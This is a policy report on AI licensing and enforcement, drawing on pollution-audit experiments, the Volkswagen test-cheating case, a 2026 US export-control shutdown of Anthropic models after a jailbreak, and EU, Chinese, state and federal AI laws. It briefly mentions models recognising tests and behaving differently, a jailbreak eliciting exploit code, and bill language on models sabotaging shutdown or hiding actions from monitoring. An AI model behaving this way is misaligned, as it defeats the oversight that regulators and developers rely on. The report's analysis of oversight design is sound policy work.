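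They then used the model to estimate what would happen if the regulator ignored each plant's record. Pollution damage would rise by 164 per cent if fines stayed constant. To hold the damage constant, the regulator would have to increase fines by 519 per cent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, since nobody has tested what happens without escalation. But the model is based on the behaviour of a very large number of plants, and the result favours escalation by a wide margin.

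Braithwaite also cites a 2016 systematic review of research on deterring corporate crime. It concluded that a mixture of measures is likely to work better than any single one.

### Who chooses the auditor

Escalation works only if the regulator knows who is breaking the rules. In 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring highly polluting plants to submit a yearly report from a private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times and measure the pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480), but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

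Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution board. They randomly put about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

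Near the end of the experiment, engineers also repeated readings at plants that had stayed under the old rules. Auditors had reported 7 per cent of these plants above the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the engineers found 59 per cent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers' readings. An auditor who makes up a reading has good reason to put it slightly below the limit, since a very low reading might look suspicious.

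Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly for the plants under the new rules, so the change in incentives caused the improvement.

The plants responded by cutting average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure based on how much readings vary from plant to plant. Most of the reduction was in waste water. The dirtiest plants accounted for almost all of the overall reduction, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed.

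The board's penalties probably explain this. It threatened to close a plant or ordered its electricity cut off in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where inspectors found pollution less than one and a half times the limit, and in over 70 per cent of cases where they found more than ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit, so it had little reason to spend money on cleaner equipment.

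Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the new rules caused the change. But the experiment tested the rules together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect might fade after two years, for instance if the engineers began to collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the scheme cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

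Evidence from China suggests another way round such rules. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* examines cities where outside firms run the air-quality monitoring stations. The cities did not choose these firms, and the assignments were unrelated to a city's economy or pollution. Some cities later signed other contracts with their monitoring firm, and air pollution dropped noticeably around the time of signing. A company could similarly buy influence over an assigned AI auditor by hiring it as a consultant. American law already restricts the other services that financial auditors may sell to companies they audit, and an AI licence could set similar limits for AI auditors.

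### More inspections achieved little by themselves

The same researchers ran a second experiment in Gujarat during those years, on the government's own inspections. According to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, they randomly chose 481 of 960 heavily polluting plants for extra visits. Each of the 481 was due at least one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had about a two in three chance of another in each later quarter. The board could not choose which of them received the extra visits.

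*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that more than doubling the number of pollution inspections at industrial plants improved compliance only slightly. The probable reason is that the added visits were made at random and found few of the extreme polluters that the regulator was willing to punish.

When the board chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of all plants less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest as many as ten times. Duflo and colleagues used a model based on the experiment to estimate that inspections chosen by the board cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The small effect of the extra visits is an experimental result, but the threefold difference comes from a simulation.

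Random checks worked well on Gujarat's auditors because an auditor whose readings might be repeated at any plant has to report honestly at all of them. They worked badly on factories because an inspector looking for serious offenders should start with the most likely ones. But the board had poor information about pollution even when it chose the plants itself, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions. A regulator could choose a few visits at random so that it occasionally inspects companies it has no reason to suspect.

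### Good behaviour on test days

A company may also behave well only when it expects to be checked. To save money, the EPA lets many American monitoring sites measure airborne particles only every sixth day, and it publishes the dates a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to examine pollution on the other five days.

Pollution around these sites was 1.6 per cent lower on days when the monitors ran. The gap grew to more than 7 per cent in counties that had recently come close to the legal limit, and almost disappeared when the air in those same counties had been clean. There was no gap around monitors that ran every day, and it disappeared where a monitor that ran every sixth day closed permanently. Weather and traffic do not follow a six-day cycle, so people were almost certainly responding to the monitoring schedule.

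The penalties for missing this standard fall on whole areas. States and counties can lose federal road money, and factories there face stricter rules. Local governments seem to have helped lower the readings. Across 346 cities and metropolitan areas, Zou found that public warnings asking residents to pollute less were 10 per cent more likely on days when the monitors ran. The result is therefore good evidence about predictable monitoring, but weaker evidence about how one licence holder would behave.

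Daily monitoring would have cost about $41,000 a year per site, instead of $21,000. Across roughly 600 sites, the EPA's six-day schedule saved about $12 million a year.

Whoever runs a monitor can switch it off when the readings would look bad. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American environmental monitors for suspicious gaps in their records. They found clusters of monitors in 14 metropolitan areas that appeared to shut down strategically. An AI licence that required a company to keep logs would need to treat unexplained gaps as a breach, because otherwise the company could leave out the records of its worst days.

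Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The cars passed their certification tests, and later checks by manufacturers and the EPA, which tested only a few dozen vehicles a year, also failed to reveal the problem. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered it by measuring the cars' emissions on the road.

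In September 2015, the EPA formally accused Volkswagen of cheating on emissions tests. The company pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. One case cannot show how common such cheating is, but it shows that a company can completely defeat a test if it knows the procedure in advance.

AI models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it, even if nobody at the company intended this. An AI regulator would therefore need evidence of how a model behaves when it does not recognise a test, for example from unannounced testing through ordinary customer accounts or records of the model's behaviour with real users.

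### How often regulators act

Enforcement counts are available for some agencies, but they are hard to interpret. TV Technology's *Government report attacks FCC’s tactics* reports that the FCC received about 454,000 complaints from 2003 to 2006 and opened 46,000 investigations, only 9 per cent of which led to enforcement action. The figures come from the Government Accountability Office's *FCC Has Made Some Progress in the Management of Its Enforcement Program* (2008).

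A low rate could mean that the FCC was lenient or that most of the complaints were unfounded. The FCC's data were too poor for the auditors to tell which. In a later report covering cases from 2014 to 2016, GAO found that the FCC still had not quantified most of its enforcement goals.

The FCC has a better record of collecting fines once it has imposed them. In 2015 its enforcement chief, Travis LeBlanc, said it had collected 86 per cent of the fines imposed over the previous two years, according to Next TV's *FCC's LeBlanc*. That figure excludes fines that the FCC proposed but never made final. The average time to resolve a proposed fine had fallen from 19 months in 2011 to eight in 2014.

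Enforcement can also change sharply while the law stays the same. Ayres and Braithwaite report that by 1982, early in Ronald Reagan's presidency, the EPA's enforcement actions under the Clean Water Act had fallen to 27 per cent of their 1977 peak. After a public backlash, they rose to 30 per cent above that peak by 1984. The American workplace safety agency imposed no fines above $100,000 in Reagan's first term and 57 in the second. A company that holds a licence for ten years may therefore face strict enforcement in some years and little in others.

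### Do regulators revoke the licences of essential companies?

Regulators do revoke licences, but often those of small companies. In 2025 the FCC revoked the licence of one radio or television station because its owner had not paid regulatory fees or answered the FCC's order, according to Pillsbury's *FCC Enforcement Monitor July 2025* (2025). In February 2026 the FCC gave the owner of a Texas radio station 60 days to pay about $18,500 or risk losing its licence. Mishkind (2026) noted that this owner had already lost or surrendered eight other stations. By contrast, EchoStar, whose licences were worth tens of billions of dollars, sold them with the FCC's approval.

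Gujarat's pollution board was surprisingly severe. In the year before the audit experiment, it had the electricity or water cut off at least once at about 10 per cent of the plants. But the plants were small or medium-sized, each with less than about $2 million of capital, and the state had thousands of others.

When a company is hard to replace, regulators usually stop the dangerous activity but leave the licence in place. The NRC closed the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1987 after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty, then let it restart in 1989. At Davis-Besse, the NRC refrained from ordering even a temporary shutdown. Boeing kept its certificates throughout the 737 MAX grounding and the production cap. Ofgem removed energy suppliers only after they had failed.

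These cases support the claim that regulators rarely revoke the licence of an essential company that can still operate, but they are well-known cases rather than a representative sample, so they cannot show how often it happens. A proper test would compare large and small licence holders that had committed similar breaches. It would also have to separate the effect of being essential from the effect of being rich, since large companies can afford better lawyers and longer appeals.

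Rare use of a power might also mean that the threat works. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a study of 96 Australian regulators, which identified a group that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. The central bank could take over other banks, for example, and the broadcasting tribunal could close a station. Ayres and Braithwaite call such agencies "benign big guns" and suggest that companies cooperate because the final sanction is so severe. But the study could not measure whether these agencies achieved their goals, so they might have rarely used their powers because companies were obeying them or because they were tolerating breaches.

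How a regulator responds to evidence of a serious breach shows whether its threat to revoke a licence works. If the regulator escalates and the company complies before revocation, the threat is probably working. If the regulator keeps granting extensions, companies will learn that it won't carry out the threat.

### From factories to AI developers

Gujarat's factories operate under official consents, and a plant that breaks the terms of its consent can face a fine or closure. These consents are in effect licences, so the audits were checking compliance with licence conditions. The finding about who pays the auditor is the most likely to apply to AI, because the conflict of interest does not depend on what the auditor measures. An evaluator that an AI developer chooses and pays has the same conflict, and Cruise's regulators relied partly on a report from a law firm that the company had hired.

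Checking an AI auditor's work would be harder than checking a waste water test. Two engineers who sample the same waste water a week apart should get similar results, and the law sets a numerical limit. Two teams testing a model's safeguards may get very different results because one team is better at finding weaknesses, or because the developer updated the model between the tests. The licence would have to require the company to keep the tested version available, and both teams would need to follow an agreed method while still having time to try their own attacks.

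The number of auditors and companies also matters. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, so the researchers could assign auditors at random and expect each firm to find other work. A country might have only a handful of frontier developers and a few teams able to test their models, and some members of those teams may have worked for the developers or want to. Random assignment would protect independence less in such a small field, but payment from a central fund and repeat tests by a government team would still be possible.

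The plants in Gujarat had good reason to take an honest audit seriously, because they had seen the board cut off their neighbours' electricity. A new AI regulator would have no such record, so accurate audits might change little until it had imposed a severe sanction on at least one developer.

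## What happened when the United States used export licensing to withdraw two AI models?

In June 2026 the US government imposed a severe sanction on Anthropic, a frontier AI developer, although the country had no AI licensing law. The Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners. Anthropic switched off its two newest models within hours, and the controls lasted 18 days.

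| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | The general public | A few cyber-defence partners |
| 12 June | Commerce Department requires a licence for access by foreigners | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Department exempts listed organisations from the Mythos 5 requirement | No customers | The listed organisations |
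| 30 June | Department lifts the controls | No customers until the next day | The listed organisations |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access | The general public | Approved US organisations, with talks about adding others |

### A review that was meant to be voluntary

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government would help choose.

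The order does not define a trusted partner or specify when anyone else may have the model. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* therefore points out that the 30 days do not limit how long the public might wait. But the order states that its section on frontier models authorises no mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, so a developer that ignored the review would break no rule.

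### The letter of 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer so that its users could search for weaknesses in their own software.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak, a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Scoop*, 2026). Anthropic did not address that claim in either of its two public statements on the episode.

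At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally.

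Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department does not have to publish a proposed rule or invite comments first. It has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the department require a licence where goods or technology might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick said officials feared this would happen with Anthropic's models, according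 to Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But he applied the requirement to foreigners from every country, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

### Why a rule about foreigners affected Americans

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. The only way to be sure of complying that evening was to disable both models for everyone.

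The order even covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Lutnick exempted these employees from the Mythos 5 requirement two weeks later.

Export law probably does not cover ordinary use of a hosted model. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable 5 user receives only the model's answers, not its weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the technology. The department itself had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if it transferred no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives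 passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

The department might respond that a foreign laboratory could copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the replies. It might also argue that some replies count as controlled technology, for example if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. Legion, an American legal-software startup that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, challenged the order in court on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, before the court ruled.

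### What Anthropic changed, and what testers found

On 26 June Lutnick let organisations named in an annex to a second letter use Mythos 5 without a licence. The annex listed more than 100, according to a Reuters report relayed by The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quoted Lutnick as writing that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but he did not explain what that meant. He also reserved the right to change the list at any time.

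Before the department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier with the government's help. The company reported that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. This figure covers one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks others. California had a similar problem with Waymo's first fix for construction zones.

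Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the change. By Anthropic's own account, they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, their finding can't explain why the government considered Fable 5 too dangerous on 12 June but not on 30 June. Two days before the shutdown, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that the administration had told the department's evaluators to stop publishing reports on leading models.

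Anthropic also announced four commitments:

- It would give the government early access to models that substantially advanced capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards.
- It would investigate significant jailbreaks quickly and notify officials.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would help develop a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

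The first two resemble licence conditions but are less precise. American nuclear operators have deadlines for their reports, while Anthropic said only "quickly". Anthropic also did not mention a penalty for missing any of the commitments. It is unclear whether these commitments are the ones Lutnick mentioned in his letter.

### OpenAI's limited launch and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned an open launch of its GPT-5.6 models, but at the government's request it released them on 26 June only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

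No published order required OpenAI to wait, but the request came from an official who had just forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models, which gave the request more weight. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the controls on Anthropic, imposed two weeks earlier, had shown what might happen to a company that refused. OpenAI described the limited launch as the best way to reach wider availability, which is compatible with that explanation.

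The review framework that the June order called for should have made later decisions more predictable. The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final, but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the companies that had read it were large ones and that open-source developers had largely been left out. A small developer could therefore be preparing a release without knowing what the government would ask of it.

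Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents. In September it received 132 pages of records, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). In October, the unanswered questions listed in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still included which models the framework covered. By early November, the administration had declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

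Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knew the exact questions in a cyber test could train a model to do badly on them, much as Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish which models it reviews, how long a review takes and how a company can contest the result.

### Emergency step or licensing without rules?

The case for the order starts with Anthropic's own statement that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model, and better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model, so only its safeguards kept those abilities from the public. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that a credible partner of both sides had shown how to get past them and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The government could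 already send an export letter, whereas the voluntary framework was not due until August and could not have forced Anthropic to do anything.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed nothing new. It reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep that ability from attackers. It did deprive defenders of a useful tool, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that more than a hundred technology and security executives complained of this in a letter to the administration.

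Critics with different politics objected to the process. The free-market R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* calls the letter the mandatory preclearance that the executive order had ruled out. The left-leaning Center for American Progress largely agrees, but accepts that acting against the model may have been legitimate. The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, so some people suspected retaliation. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a transparent and fair process.

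A short emergency halt was defensible. Officials had a report from a credible source about a model with unusual offensive abilities, and they could not have known immediately how serious the jailbreak was. That justification weakened as the days passed, because testing could show whether other models had the same abilities. When the FAA issues a similar emergency order, it must follow it with an immediate proceeding. But Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that no other agency had reviewed the Anthropic decision and that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

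### Easy to switch off, hard to satisfy

A government can withdraw a hosted model quickly. Anthropic controlled access to both models, so it could cut off hundreds of millions of people in one evening, which would have been impossible with an open-weight model. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, which also made the sanction easier to impose than closing the whole company.

The order took effect quickly but was imprecise. It was aimed at foreigners but cut off Americans as well, because nobody had required Anthropic to build a way of restricting its models by nationality. California, by contrast, requires driverless car companies to prepare for orders to leave an area.

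Anthropic also had to work out what would end the ban. Sacks's account implied that it should fix the jailbreak. The regulation Lutnick cited concerned foreign military intelligence, which implied that Anthropic needed better checks on who was using the models. The official who spoke to Axios said that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which Anthropic could not do. The company could therefore have done what one explanation called for without satisfying officials who wanted something else.

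On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to lift the requirement and who would decide. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), published by Representative Sam Liccardo's office, they also asked whether the department had judged other models by the same standard. When California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits, it told the company what it had to do to get them back. Anthropic had no comparable list of steps, and other developers had no list of what to do to avoid a similar requirement.

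## Which laws and bills already impose licence-like duties on AI developers?

The European Union, China and California already have laws that put continuing duties on AI developers, and New York's applies from January 2027. Congress had given no agency a specific power to halt a dangerous AI model, so in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law. Two bills introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would add federal duties and a power to stop a model.

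| Law or bill | Main continuing duty | Deadline for incident reports | Power to stop a model | Maximum fine | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the model and reduce serious risks | "Without undue delay" | Restrict, withdraw or recall it | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |
| China's generative AI measures | Keep illegal content out of the service | Promptly, for illegal content | Suspend the service | Depends on which other law the company broke | In force since August 2023 |
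| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | None | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it | 72 hours | None | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Follow a published framework and submit to outside audits | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | Emergency orders | $10 million a day for breaking an order | Bill |
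| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep a working way to shut the model down | 15 days | Emergency orders | $20 million a day for breaking an order | Bill |

### Europe can order a model off the market

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws and the FRONTIER Act. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the EU threshold. It must then test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The provider does not need the Commission's approval to release the model.

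"Without undue delay" is a vague deadline, so a voluntary code of practice published in 2025 sets specific ones. Companies that sign the code agree to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious security breach such as stolen weights within five, and a death within ten. Most large American developers signed, but Meta refused. Companies that don't sign have to show in some other way that they meet the Act's duties.

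Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able, under the EU AI Act, to demand documents, test a model itself and require the provider to fix a problem or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine companies that do not comply. If a provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding, whereas Anthropic's promises to the US government had no legal backing of this kind.

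These powers come close to the power to vary or suspend a licence but, unlike Uber in London, a provider never has to win a renewal. The model stays on the market until the Commission has built a case against it, and the Act sets no timetable for doing so. The Commission has had these powers for only a few months, so there is little evidence of how quickly it would act. A recall would also not affect downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

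### China checks a service before launch

China's system is the closest of these to a licence. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a category that includes most chatbots, the company must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

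Officials test the service and can hold back its release, although the law calls this process a filing. The company first tests its own model. National guidance issued in 2024 called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers in a sample had to be acceptable. The company also had to show that the model refused the questions it should refuse and did not refuse too many others. It sends the results to its provincial regulator, which does its own checks before passing the application to the national regulator. A business that builds an application on a model already filed this way usually goes through a simpler local registration.

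The duties continue after launch. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Officials can suspend a service if the provider refuses to fix a breach or the breach is serious.

China has therefore shown that a government can require hundreds of AI services to undergo an official check without stopping companies from releasing competitive models. Its experience is weaker evidence that such checks can control catastrophic risk, since many of the test questions concern political and other forbidden content. The measures also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering to the public, so a developer could run a very capable model internally without filing.

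### California and New York mostly require disclosure

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to publish a report on each new model. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

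A large developer breaks the law if it does not follow its own framework. This resembles the British nuclear conditions, except that no Californian agency has to judge whether the framework is adequate. A developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York came closer than California to setting a safety standard. The RAISE Act, as its legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. New York kept a shorter reporting deadline and created an AI office in its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Large developers will have to file an ownership statement with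 that office. Neither state gave an agency the power to suspend a model.

### The FRONTIER Act licenses the auditors

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists five original cosponsors, including Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. The bill's duties increase with the developer's size, measured over the previous three years.

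| Developer | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI development over three years | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each model; report serious incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a framework and follow it; hire an auditor every year; register |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed assessor |

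A developer must meet both financial tests to move up a level. A developer that had spent billions but sold almost nothing would therefore have no duty to publish a framework or hire an auditor. The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds and the computing-power threshold, but could not lower them. This limit is a serious weakness if developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power.

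The bill's registration requirement is weaker than a licence. A large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it has filed a current statement of its ownership and contacts and paid a fee, but officials have no power to refuse a complete statement or to withdraw a registration for unsafe conduct. A company that failed to register would pay $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is trivial for a developer of this size.

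Under the bill, the actual licences go to "independent verification organizations", the assessors that very large developers must hire. An ordinary auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own framework, while a licensed assessor must also judge whether the framework is good enough, which California's law leaves to the developer. The bill's standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody has a reliable way to calculate either, so two competent assessors could easily disagree.

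The assessor reports to the department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommendations, and the assessor has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. If the assessor learns something that invalidates an earlier favourable finding, it must report again within a week.

Several of these provisions address problems seen in Gujarat's pollution audits. Assessors must show that they are independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding sources. The department can order another assessment to "reproduce or validate" a finding, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated some of the auditors' readings. But the developer still chooses its assessor, as Gujarat's plants did under the old rules.

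The department would have to revoke an assessor's licence on several grounds, including that a model the assessor had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless the assessor had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it adequately. This gives assessors a reason to look hard for faults, but it might also make them recommend every possible precaution to protect themselves. If only two or three organisations could do the work, the department would hesitate to revoke a licence, as regulators do with other companies they cannot replace. The bill requires Congress's auditors to report every year on whether there are enough assessors.

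The bill also contains no express penalty for rejecting the assessor's recommendations, although a developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for denying the assessor access or failing to answer its report. The assessor must refer a case to the Commerce Secretary only if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk. To penalise a developer for a serious weakness that falls short of that, the department would have to find a breach of its minimum requirements for frameworks or of the developer's own framework.

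### Orders of 45 and 90 days

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers incidents such as a model helping with a biological weapon, or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. An order could apply to one group of users, one purpose or one means of access, and could cover internal use as well as public release.

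The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. Before issuing it, the Secretary normally warns the developer and gives it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. If a developer asked on day 5, for example, the decision would be due by day 35, and the provisional order would lapse by day 42 unless a final order had replaced it. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts.

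Every order must state what would end it and, where a fix is possible, describe the fix. The Secretary has 14 days to answer a request to lift the order. Anthropic had no such criteria or deadlines in June. But the bill protects developers less in other respects. Apart from constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final one was issued, so a developer could lose several weeks of business before a judge considered whether the evidence was sound. Controls as short as June's could have begun and ended in that time.

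An order also covers modified versions of the model, including versions that someone has fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model. It extends to models developed after the order if their training relied substantially on the original model's outputs. Without these provisions, a developer could make a small change, give the model a new name and put it back on sale.

An order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It could stop an open-weight developer from releasing an improved version, but it could not stop a stranger who had already downloaded the old weights from using them independently.

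The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This is clearly meant to prevent a repeat of what happened in June, but it applies only when the government gives that risk as its reason. A future Secretary could instead cite foreign military intelligence, as Howard Lutnick did in June, and argue that export law still applied.

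### A working off switch

The AI Kill Switch Act, also introduced on 23 July, is much narrower. The bill, sponsored by the California Democrat Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require the largest providers to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all its users, or suspend particular accounts and patterns of use. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules. It would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version. Moving customers to an earlier version is a simple way to maintain service for those that depend on the model, such as hospitals or power companies.

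This requirement addresses Anthropic's problem in June, when it could not block some users without blocking all of them. But the bill does not expressly require providers to test their shutdown systems, so a provider might discover only in an emergency that part of its system no longer worked.

The bill covers systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, at market prices. It applies only if the provider offers the technology to others through an API or a similar service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A model that a developer used only internally would be exempt, and so would one from a new company with no sales the year before. If the bill's phrase "such technology" means a single model, even an established developer's newest model might be exempt until it had a full year of sales. The department could correct this, because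 the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

A provider would have 15 days to report a "covered incident". The term includes a model sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, hiding its actions from monitoring, escaping its operator's control, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Fifteen days is a very long time to allow for reporting events like these. A nuclear operator has at most eight hours to notify its regulator of a serious fault, and the FRONTIER Act would allow three days.

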